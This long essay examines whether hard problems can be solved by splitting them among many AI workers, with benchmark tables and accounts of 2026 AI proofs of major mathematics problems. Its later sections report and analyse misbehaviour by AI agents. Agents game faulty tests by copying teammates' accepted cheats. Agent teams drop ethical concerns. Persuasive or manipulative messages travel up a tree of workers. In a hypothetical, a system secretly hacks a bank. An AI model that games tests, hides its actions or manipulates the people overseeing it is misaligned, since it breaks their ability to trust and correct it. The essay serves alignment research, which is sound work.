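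Very small pieces are most useful when workers make many mistakes, so it makes sense to use larger pieces as models become more reliable. Suppose a model gets one move in a thousand wrong. By the team's cost formula, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would less than double the expected cost of a correct solution. Giving each call 10,000 moves would multiply that cost by several thousand, because almost every call would make an error.

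Meyerson's team also tried a version in which the models split the tasks. It used some calls to propose ways to break a task into two simpler ones, others to vote on the proposals, and others to solve the smallest pieces or choose how to combine the results. The team called the results on multiplying large numbers promising, but the distributive law guarantees that a good decomposition exists for multiplication. They think the central open question is whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way, or for which finding the split takes too much computing.

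### Models that choose the pieces

Zhang and colleagues had the model do the splitting on a wider range of tasks. Their recursive language model stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the model's context window. The model receives only the text's length, its opening, and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up, and send pieces to further model calls. The code stores the answers in other variables, and the model receives only the start of anything the code prints. The setup is much like Ought's system of pointers with a programming language added. A short loop can start a separate call for every line of the text, so the model doesn't have to write out thousands of subquestions.

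The main tests used GPT-5 for the top call and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. The four tasks were questions about collections of code, research questions whose answers were scattered over 1,000 documents, questions that required labelling nearly every line of a long list, and questions about nearly all the pairs of lines in such a list. Scores are out of 100.

| Arrangement | Program code | 1,000 documents | Lines of a list | Pairs of lines |
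|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text itself | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no delegation | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of delegation | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

In the first two columns, nearly all the improvement came from storing the text outside the model and searching it with code. GPT-5 scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit into its context window. Once they were in a variable, delegation added only three or four points. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored slightly higher still, at 94.0, when the documents were in a file. So these columns support pointers more than factored cognition.

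Delegation mattered on the lists, where the model has to judge every line. It let models ask a fresh call about each line and use code to count or combine the answers, instead of falling back on searching for keywords. The lists of pairs were only 32,000 tokens long, so GPT-5 could see a whole list at once, but it still failed almost completely. Many calls that each saw a piece did far better, which is what Christiano's scheme requires.

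The pairs don't answer Byrnes's doubt that workers could notice conflicts between reports that nobody had read together. Byrnes was worried about connections that nobody had thought to ask about, but each question about the list specified what kind of pair to look for, so the workers knew which facts to extract from each line.

Deeper trees did not always help. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, scored 48.0 on lines of a list with one level of delegation but only 26.0 with two. On program code it did best with no delegation, at 66.0, and worst with three levels, at 44.0. Zhang and colleagues traced these declines to errors in the code that the model wrote, which delegation passed on to the calls below. Whether an extra level helps therefore depends on the worker.

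A second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of subproblems that depend on one another. The results depended heavily on choosing the right pieces to split each problem into.

| Field | GPT-5.2 alone | With delegation | With delegation and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
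| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The hints told the model how to decompose the problems. With them, it reliably drew up a graph of the subproblems and solved each in its own call. Without them, it split the work so badly in mathematics and computer science, two of the five fields, that it lost most of the score it got working alone. Every problem in the test was built from subproblems, so there was always a way to split it, and the model could have solved more than it did.

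Another result gives some support to Saunders's idea of a manual for workers. When Zhang's team added worked examples of decomposition to the model's instructions, the model made better first splits and scored higher on the list task, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. The model often recovered from a bad first split, but the first split still had a large effect on the final score.

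They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recorded runs in which a much larger model had split up long texts. Its scores on the four main tasks rose by a median of 28%, and it worked more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. A model can therefore learn some skill at decomposition from another model's examples. This training differs from Christiano's distillation, in which the new model learns to give the tree's answers without the tree. It was also a single round with a stronger model as the teacher, so it doesn't show whether a model could keep improving by learning from teams of its own copies.

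The cost was often competitive. On the 1,000 documents, a run with one level of delegation cost $0.99 on average, while having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would have cost $1.50 to $2.75. The typical run of the recursive system was also cheaper than a plain call to GPT-5. But some runs repeated work without making progress and made a great many calls, which raised the average cost above that of the plain model.

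### Which tasks gain from a team

Many teams of models have to act on a changing world, unlike a tree that answers questions about a fixed text. These teams consist of agents, which are models that repeatedly take an action, such as searching the web or running code, read the result, and decide what to do next. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and the software combined their results. In the second, a coordinator directed the agents, and in the third, they messaged one another as equals. The fourth used both a coordinator and messages between equals. Single agents and teams had the same tasks, tools and total amount of computing.

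A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, and a team of equals did 9.2% better at browsing the web. At planning in a game, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages. Compression does little harm when the parts of a task are separate, as in financial analysis, but a lot when each move limits the next, as in the planning game.

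Solving the Towers of Hanoi also takes a long sequence of moves in which each limits the next, yet splitting it into a million calls worked. The difference is probably what the workers had to pass on. A list of disk positions gives the next worker everything that matters about earlier moves, and every worker already had the strategy. An agent halfway through an ordinary plan would also have to pass on its reasons for rejecting other plans and the moves it intended to make later, and it may not manage to write all of that down. If this is right, the length of the chain matters less than whether a short message can hold everything the next worker needs.

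Teams also differed in how much they amplified individual mistakes. By Kim and colleagues' measure, mistakes were amplified 17.2 times when team members worked separately and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work before combining it. Splitting a task therefore did less damage when someone could see several pieces together.

Extra agents generally made results worse on tasks that a single agent already got right more than 45% of the time. Single models keep improving, so a tree or team that helps today may make results worse with later models. The exact threshold is uncertain because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results. That model did, however, pick the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it.

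These comparisons are most relevant to the competitive version of the hypothesis, which concerns what a tree can do with the same resources. A team with a fixed number of tokens has to divide them among its members and use some for messages. The results are much weaker evidence about what a team could do with a hundred times as many tokens. The agents also remembered their own earlier steps, unlike workers who leave after each piece.

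### What engineers report

Companies that build agents reached similar conclusions in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a research system in which a lead agent plans a search and assigns separate lines of inquiry to several other agents, each with its own context window. On the company's internal test, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent, but it used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic's engineers recommended such teams for broad searches but not for most programming, where the parts depend on one another.

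Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published an essay titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents* the same month. In its example, one agent builds the background for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes, and another builds the bird. The first misunderstands its job and makes something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that neither fits that background nor moves like the original, and a third agent has to combine the two. Cognition argued that every action contains unstated decisions, such as the style of the graphics, and that agents who can't see one another's work will make conflicting ones. It recommended a single agent with the full history for most purposes.

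The two companies disagree less than the title suggests. In a search, two agents reading different web pages rarely interfere with each other, and the lead agent can ignore a poor report. The pieces of a program, however, have to fit together exactly. Human crowds showed the same difference when they assembled advice about plungers easily but had trouble assembling a website.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for the best team size for building web applications. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, so beyond eight the total grew faster than the number of agents. Token use reflects effort and does not measure how good the applications were. A large team can also be worth the extra tokens if the problem is hard enough.

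### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest team to solve a famous problem was made up of about 10,000 OpenAI agents. In September 2026 they solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem is whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, under a smooth outside force.

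OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes part of how the company divided the work. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Staff assigned some groups of agents to the two versions in which flows always stay smooth, and other groups to the two in which flows can break down. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point.

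Agents could message others in their own group, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet. The staff encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new instructions for the rest. The group that found the proof had received such instructions. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

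OpenAI did not say how the agents within a group split the work, how long each one ran or how much each could read, but its totals give a rough idea of how much each agent did. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, though these averages are somewhat too high for the winning group because other groups contributed to the totals. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message, so they did a great deal of thinking between messages.

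Thirteen million tokens in 88 hours is 41 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a model writing continuously. The figures are therefore consistent with agents that each worked for most of the effort, although a succession of short-lived agents could have produced the same total. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed about a hundred years to match the output of all the agents.

This was very different from Ought's tree, because the agents could talk to their peers and look things up themselves, and the staff moved promising ideas between groups. There is also no comparison with fewer agents given the same number of tokens, so nobody can tell how much dividing the work contributed to the proof and how much came from a better model with an enormous budget. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate from OpenAI's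 Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

The agents also started from an idea that people had found. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow. By 2023, he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had used it to make a version of the Euler equations break down. But when they combined the layers, the outside force driving the fluid was no longer smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. Quanta Magazine describes the remaining hurdle as finding a similar cascade of layers with a smooth force. The agents found one, which was hard. The change of direction that made this possible came from one researcher who worked on the problem for years.

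Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on closely related problems, suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from work he had done with its models. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see that work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve the models. In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a solution. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as stronger than OpenAI's.

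### The Riemann hypothesis in 175,187 files

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Williams thinks that is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written.

The discovery seems to have come from a long conversation between one mathematician and a model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His chief example is a chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.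 Claude suggested using a chain of length √X to study a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

A suggestion like this resembles the leaps credited to Ramanujan. Claude made the suggestion after Alpöge had led it into the right setting, and it could draw on several parts of mathematics at once. Alpöge's account gives no reason to think that a worker who had seen only a fragment of the problem would have made the same suggestion.

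The same day, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reported the first results from checking the proof. The code consisted of 175,187 modules, or separate files, with an average of about 97 lines each (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He ran every module through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks whether each step follows from the rules, and it rejected none. To check a module, the kernel needs the steps in it and the statements of any earlier results it uses, but not the proofs of those results or any information about the module's purpose.

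This is almost pure factored evaluation, but it covers only whether the steps are valid. Someone also has to check that the last line states the Riemann hypothesis, because a flawless proof of a different statement would not prove the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that four separate checks established both points.

- Experts in number theory and Lean had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library on which the proof builds.
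- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps.
- Two independent tools compared what the code proves with the statement in Mathlib and found an exact match.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw steps. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result.

The whole process took about a day. No one had to understand how the proof works, and the Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to explanations of its new ideas when they certified it. One wrong step anywhere in the 17 million lines would have been grounds to reject the proof, but the kernel could detect such a step by checking only its immediate surroundings.

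### Checking in pieces and discovering in pieces

The two proofs leave no doubt that, in mathematics, workers with no context can check an argument of any length once someone has written it out in small enough steps. They give much weaker support to the claim that workers with little context can discover such an argument. In the Navier–Stokes case, agents that could message one another and look things up developed a method that a person had invented, while staff carried ideas between groups. In the Riemann case, a mathematician chose the approach and a model with a wide view of the subject carried it out.

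Reliable checking helps with discovery, because a tree can try many ideas and keep only those that work. It also gives developers a clear signal for training. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". A transit plan isn't testable in that sense, because no kernel can check whether it is good.

Even in mathematics, someone had to know roughly how the proof would go before they could write 175,187 modules that fit together. In the Towers of Hanoi, the strategy came before the million moves. In LongCoT-mini, delegation beat the model working on the undivided problem in every field only after researchers had told the model how to find the pieces. In each case, a worker or researcher who could see the whole problem decided how to divide it.

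### A test with strict limits

A fair test of discovery would remove that view. The closest existing design is in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), which trains models to use the kind of recursion that Yang and colleagues analysed. When the model reaches a subproblem, it opens a new context, solves the subproblem there, and returns only the answer. It can open more contexts from within that one. The model has access only to the context it is working in, so while solving a subproblem it can't look back at the original problem or at other branches. Ought's workspaces have the same structure, although a context can be much longer than what a person could read in fifteen minutes.

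To match a human worker, each call might be limited to reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500. A person with 15 minutes could read that much in six, at 250 words a minute, and type the reply in the other nine. The writing limit has to include private reasoning, because many models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Calls could pass on pointers and open small parts of what the pointers refer to. They could not search the internet or keep files, except through questions and answers.

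The problems should depend on ideas that the model has not learned. The organisers could invent a branch of mathematics, with its own definitions and theorems that build on one another, or they could test an older model on a subject developed after its training ended. If workers had to write their solutions in Lean, a computer could check them instead of a person. The model would still have its general skill at mathematics, so the experiment would test whether a tree can build new concepts on what the model already knows, as a student does partway through a textbook.

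Four arrangements, each with the same total number of tokens, would separate the possible reasons for success.

| Arrangement | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything and keeps its notes | What the model can do without being divided |
| Many short attempts that never communicate | How far luck and automatic checking go |
| A tree that follows a decomposition written by experts | Whether small workers can carry out a good plan |
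| A tree that has to find its own decomposition | Whether small workers can also find the plan |

If the last tree solved problems that the short attempts could not, and kept solving harder ones as it grew, that would be the first good evidence that discoveries can be made in pieces. If only the expert-designed tree succeeded, the hard part would be finding the decomposition, as it apparently was in Zhang's tests on mathematics. If a tree failed even with the experts' plan, that would suggest that the limits on reading and writing were too tight for the subject, and the organisers could relax them until it succeeded.

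Such a tree could be far larger than any that Ought could fill with people. If each call used 500 tokens, the Navier–Stokes agents' output would be enough for 260 million workspaces. That would allow a tree with 26 levels below the first, in which every worker asks two subquestions. An experiment a thousandth that size would still have 260,000 workers, more than six times as many as the largest group in the human version of this test.

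Problems that can be checked automatically wouldn't test the kind of judgement that the transit plan needs. To test that, the organisers could give the trees long collections of documents and ask for a recommendation, then have experts who had read everything compare it with a single agent's recommendation. The experts would sometimes disagree, so this part would need many more cases. It would also be the only part in which a tree could give a bad answer even though none of its steps was false.

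## Whether a tree keeps the good intentions of its members

A tree could solve every problem it receives and still do something that none of its members wanted. For alignment, the reason to build a tree is to preserve its members' good intentions, since there are more direct ways to get capability alone.

Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with the person it is talking to, which means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. In *Universality and security amplification*, he expects copies of himself to treat one another this way and to help the group notice its mistakes. But he concedes that a group may not be corrigible even if every member is.

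### The Chinese Room

Yudkowsky's argument for the same point starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room with detailed instructions for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the instructions, the person passes back sensible Chinese answers without understanding a word of them. Searle used this to argue that following a program is not enough for understanding.

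In the exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that an agent's intentions apply only to what the agent understands. He thinks the Chinese Room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person in it doesn't, so the person's good intentions may not carry over to the room. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the person inside has no way to ask for a dish they like. Yudkowsky used the name "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for a system Christiano had described to him, in which people live for one day, pass on one another's phone numbers, and have no idea of the whole.

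Letting the workers break the rules when their conscience tells them to would not help, because they wouldn't know which change would prevent harm. The agents in Yudkowsky's challenge about Hessian-free optimisation could not tell whether the method was being used for a good purpose or a bad one.

This describes a tree that runs a program nobody in it understands, such as the interpreter Elkins built. The transit tree is different, because the worker at the root knows what the city wants and reads summaries of both plans. That worker can still act on good intentions about whatever the summaries mention. But if one plan would cut off a poor district and no summary says so, the worker can't object to it.

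Workers lower in the tree may also see nothing wrong. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's scheme, gives the example of an AI system that is driving someone to an important meeting and may run over a pigeon on the way. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the pigeon is a common one or the last male passenger pigeon. Workers could judge such cases if they all had the full context, but the scheme is supposed to work without that.

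Teams of language models have lost ethical constraints in this way. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave ten consulting jobs and two programming projects to single agents and to teams of the same model. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one. For example, one client wanted to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Members with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their work without considering ethics. Some who objected got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. Human raters scored 74 of the consulting proposals for ethics, giving the single agents'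 work an average of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams' work 0.38.

The gap depended on the model, but not much on whether the team was a hierarchy or a group of equals. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting jobs but stayed at 0.14 on a project to recommend news articles. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. So dividing the work doesn't always weaken good intentions, though Ought's workers would have less context than these agents, which could email one another.

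### Where bad intentions would come from

Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he argues that misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures", processes that search through many possibilities and keep whatever scores best. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. If every round meets this condition, the result should be safe even if no worker understands the whole.

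Workers can break the condition by accident. Suppose one asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless, but answering the second means searching for whatever behavior scores highest on a description that is probably slightly wrong, and preventing the user from correcting the description might score very well. Christiano would rather ask what to do given that the description is only a best guess about the user's values, because then checking with the user remains a sensible option. He acknowledged that workers would need to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and that being sensible would not be enough.

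He also acknowledged that well-meaning agents can jointly carry out harmful optimisation, in which case "we're back to square one". Whether a tree can avoid this depends on how far hard thinking can be broken into parts. If workers can reach a good transit plan by steps that each make sense to someone, they don't need a dangerous search. If they can only generate billions of plans and keep the one they like best, that plan may just be the one most effective at gaining their approval. Yudkowsky expected that such a search, if it became much smarter than the workers, would find ways to manipulate them. Brute force is therefore much safer for the house puzzle, where anyone can check the answer, than for the transit plan.

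In a tree of models, the members may not have good intentions to begin with. Yudkowsky liked Christiano's scheme because an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person. An inexact imitation might be worse, and tests of its work could miss the difference. For example, a program can pass every test of whether it can solve a Rubik's Cube while also making the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals.

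Christiano calculated how hard it could be to catch a dishonest imitation. If the tree sends a quadrillion messages and the imitation has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting each of a billion of them, it will corrupt about a thousand messages each time the tree runs. Yet comparing the imitation's predictions with a real person's behavior a million times would change the odds that it is honest by a factor of only about 2.7, and each comparison takes a day of the person's time. Christiano thought a cleverer method would need only a handful of samples. He didn't expect perfect imitation, but hoped developers could make imperfect copies that were less clever than the original without being less well-meaning.

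### Messages that people feel they must pass on

John Wentworth described how a tree can favor persuasive claims without anyone intending it. Workers choose what to include in their answers, so claims they feel they must pass on will travel further than others. He imagined a worker far down the tree who ignores their question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is persuasive, workers pass it up the tree whether or not it is true.

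Suppose the worker at the root has to choose between two transit plans, and that the tree has three more levels, with ten subquestions per worker. One of the thousand workers at the bottom has to find out how many people use the central station at 8 a.m. These are the answers that three workers send up:

```
Bottom    "About 9,000. Urgent: whoever chooses the plan
           must know that plan B's tunnel could flood."
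Level 2   "Peak demand is 40,000 an hour. Urgent: plan B's
           tunnel could flood."
Level 1   "Plan B carries more people, but its tunnel will flood."
Root       chooses plan A
```

The worker at level 2 asked about demand and can't check the claim about flooding, but passes it on because they think leaving out a real danger would be worse than reporting a false one. The worker at level 1 has only one line for the claim and changes "could flood" to "will flood". The worker at the root, told that the tunnel will flood, can't responsibly choose it, even though nobody has looked at the tunnel. This happens without anyone lying or wishing the city harm.

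If each worker picked at random from the ten remarks they received, a remark from the bottom would be picked all three times in one case out of a thousand. If the remark is so alarming that each worker picks it nine times out of ten, this happens in 0.9³, or 73%, of cases. Both figures are the same whether or not the remark is true. In a tree of two billion workers, if one in a million writes something like this, there are about 2,000 such messages, and the one that reaches the root has probably been chosen over many others. Wentworth concluded that the tree could in effect perform an enormous search for persuasive messages, which is the kind of optimisation Christiano wants to keep out. Christiano had listed this selection among the main ways a group of corrigible people could go wrong, but thought the problem could probably be resolved.

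This selection can happen without the conflicting interests that Wei Dai stressed in his reply to Wentworth, but only if workers pass on claims they can't check. Another participant in their discussion suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable because its members so rarely test their beliefs, and asked about a version in which they could run laboratory experiments on many of the subquestions. Wentworth was much more optimistic about this version. A worker who could measure the tunnel's height above the river would stop the message at once, though no measurement would stop a persuasive but mistaken claim about how much the city should value its parks.

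Training can select for persuasion too. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* considers a person who asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as they see one they like. Distillation then trains the next model to produce likeable plans quickly. It predicts that after a few more rounds, the models would be extremely good at manipulating the person, who would have only those same models to help them notice. A bias shared by the models that write the person's summaries could be enough to steer the decision, even without the models coordinating.

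*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how well such messages survive. It used an evolutionary search to find messages that AI agents would adopt and pass on, then tested them in a chain of agents that met briefly and afterwards kept no memory of the conversation except what they had written in files. Some messages survived many meetings, though their content often drifted towards something the agents found more acceptable. Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of them.

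A manual for workers could include such a warning. But the messages in these experiments told agents to adopt a cause and recruit others, and such messages are easier to recognise than an urgent remark about a tunnel. What spreads also depends on who has influence. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that true claims spread through networks of models when the most prominent agents were the reliable ones, and false claims spread when they weren't. In a tree of copies, the workers near the root have the most influence but are no more reliable than the others.

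### Showing each worker less

Christiano's main defence against misleading messages is to limit what any worker sees. He calls a message an attack if it makes a worker stop cooperating, for example by convincing them to sabotage the group. Voting among copies, as in reliability amplification, doesn't help against an attack, because ten copies who read the same argument will all be convinced. Security amplification means combining corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

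To explain how this could work, he gives every question Q a complexity

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person who picks questions at random, using any harmless method they can think of, would pick Q. A long and very specific message is therefore complex. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker, and k⁰ the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split further. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, the group can break any complex question into pieces that are all too simple to be attacks. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one member. Christiano would next build a group out of such groups, and continue until nobody could find an attack that works. He was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one.

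Pointers let a group work on a message that no member reads in full. Suppose every worker would go wrong on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a sentence contains it, one worker receives only a pointer to a list of words, other workers each look at one word, and others combine the meanings. Perhaps nobody sees the whole phrase. An attacker would then have to get the workers to write the phrase themselves, which should be harder if the workers vary their wording at random.

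People could test Christiano's guess that 10⁸ possible inputs would be safe. Someone who writes a question every thirty seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. He expected people who are trying to find attacks to succeed at least ten to a thousand times as often as someone choosing at random, so their two million questions would be roughly as informative as 10⁸ random ones.

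Limiting what workers see also limits what they can do. Christiano accepted this loss for skills such as translation, but Dai argued that it would also affect the workers' good intentions, because being helpful is a skill that people can't fully put into words. To help someone, a person forms a picture of them, works out what they probably meant, and weighs the request against what they would approve of. Workers who each see only a few words can't do this, so the tree would take requests too literally without the workers noticing. Dai could see no clear way for an AI system to learn corrigibility safely.

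In one of Dai's examples, he asks a system to make some money and it secretly hacks into his bank, not knowing that he would object. Christiano regarded this as a lack of competence, not of good intentions. He thought a competent agent would probably avoid the mistake, and that a corrigible system that made it could still improve under correction. Hiding the theft so that Dai couldn't correct the system would be different. A worker who notices a plan to stop a "meddlesome human" from interfering should reject it, but limiting what workers see makes it less likely that any of them will see enough of the plan to recognise its purpose.

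Christiano later added that splitting messages up with pointers cannot provide security on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

The arguments so far are about what workers might do to one another, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) measured how one kind of bad behaviour spreads. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program fails. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test, for example by writing in the answer the test required.

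In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Most experiments, including those in this table, used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
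| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. Vaid offers two explanations. The label may have acted as permission, which would explain why it mattered so much. The code also showed agents how to pass a test that every honest attempt had failed, which explains why many copied cheats that they knew the system had rejected. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system accepted the cheat than afterwards. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

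Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates who had all been honest and failed. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

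The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. The evidence is limited to programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

A network of peers differs from a tree mainly in who sees what. Vaid's agents worked on the same problem as their neighbours, so they could use a neighbour's trick immediately. In a tree, workers with the same parent get different questions and don't see one another's answers, so a cheat can't spread directly between them, only up the tree in an answer or down in a later question. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that this separation also prevents workers on different subtasks from making up for one another's failures. But it cites experiments with deliberately faulty agents in which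 hierarchical oversight held up better than discussion among equals.

Replacing workers after each task should help as well. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. Each worker in a tree also starts fresh, and has even less to read than those agents did.

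Choosing among several answers may not remove cheating once it has entered the tree. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that cheating could survive when a system combined or selected candidate answers, and could lead the system to send more work to the agents that cheated.

Real trees would also have shared records. A tree that stores answers to save work will reuse a bad one wherever the same question comes up, and a manual that workers improve as they go could present a cheat as good practice. Distillation could spread a cheat furthest, because if the tree accepts one and the next model is trained on it, every worker in the next round may start out able to use it. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in training data cause lasting misalignment.

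## What amplification and debate need from the hypothesis

The damage from a bad decomposition depends on how developers use the tree. They can train a model to copy the tree's answers, reward the model for answers the tree prefers, or, without running the tree, have two models debate what it would conclude. These uses rely on different versions of the factored cognition hypothesis, so one may work where another fails.

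| Proposal | What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a tree | Workers can produce good answers in pieces | The model stops improving |
| Rewarding a model by a tree's judgement | Workers can rank answers, including ones meant to fool them | The model learns to fool the tree |
| Recursive reward modelling | Judging a piece of work splits into parts that are easier to judge | The assistants are no help to the person judging |
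| Debate | An argument made of checkable steps exists, and debaters can find a false step | True and false arguments look alike |
| Supervising each step | People can split the task into steps that make sense on their own | Developers can only train on results |

### Copying the tree's answers

Imitative amplification relies on factored generation. Beth Barnes, who studied debate with Christiano, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the final model should be equivalent to a big HCH tree. Nobody supplies answers from outside, so if workers can't reach an answer by breaking the question into pieces, no later model will learn it.

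Christiano and his co-authors require only that a person with several copies of the current model does better than one copy. This makes each round of training easier than the full hypothesis suggests. In round twenty, the person only has to split a question into subquestions that the round-nineteen model can answer. That model may answer in one step what once took a whole tree, so the subquestions can get larger as training goes on.

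But a gain in every round doesn't guarantee a large gain overall. Suppose the team beats its members by 10% in the first round and 5% in the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every round meets the requirement, yet the model never becomes more than about 21% better than at the start. A steady gain of 10% with a 4% loss in each distillation would make it about five times better after thirty rounds, but with a 10% loss it would slowly get worse.

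If distillation only copies, a model trained for thirty rounds can't give an answer that a thirty-level tree of the original workers couldn't have reached. So although the condition on each round makes training practical, the strong version of the hypothesis still has to hold for whatever the final model is supposed to do.

### Rewarding what the tree prefers

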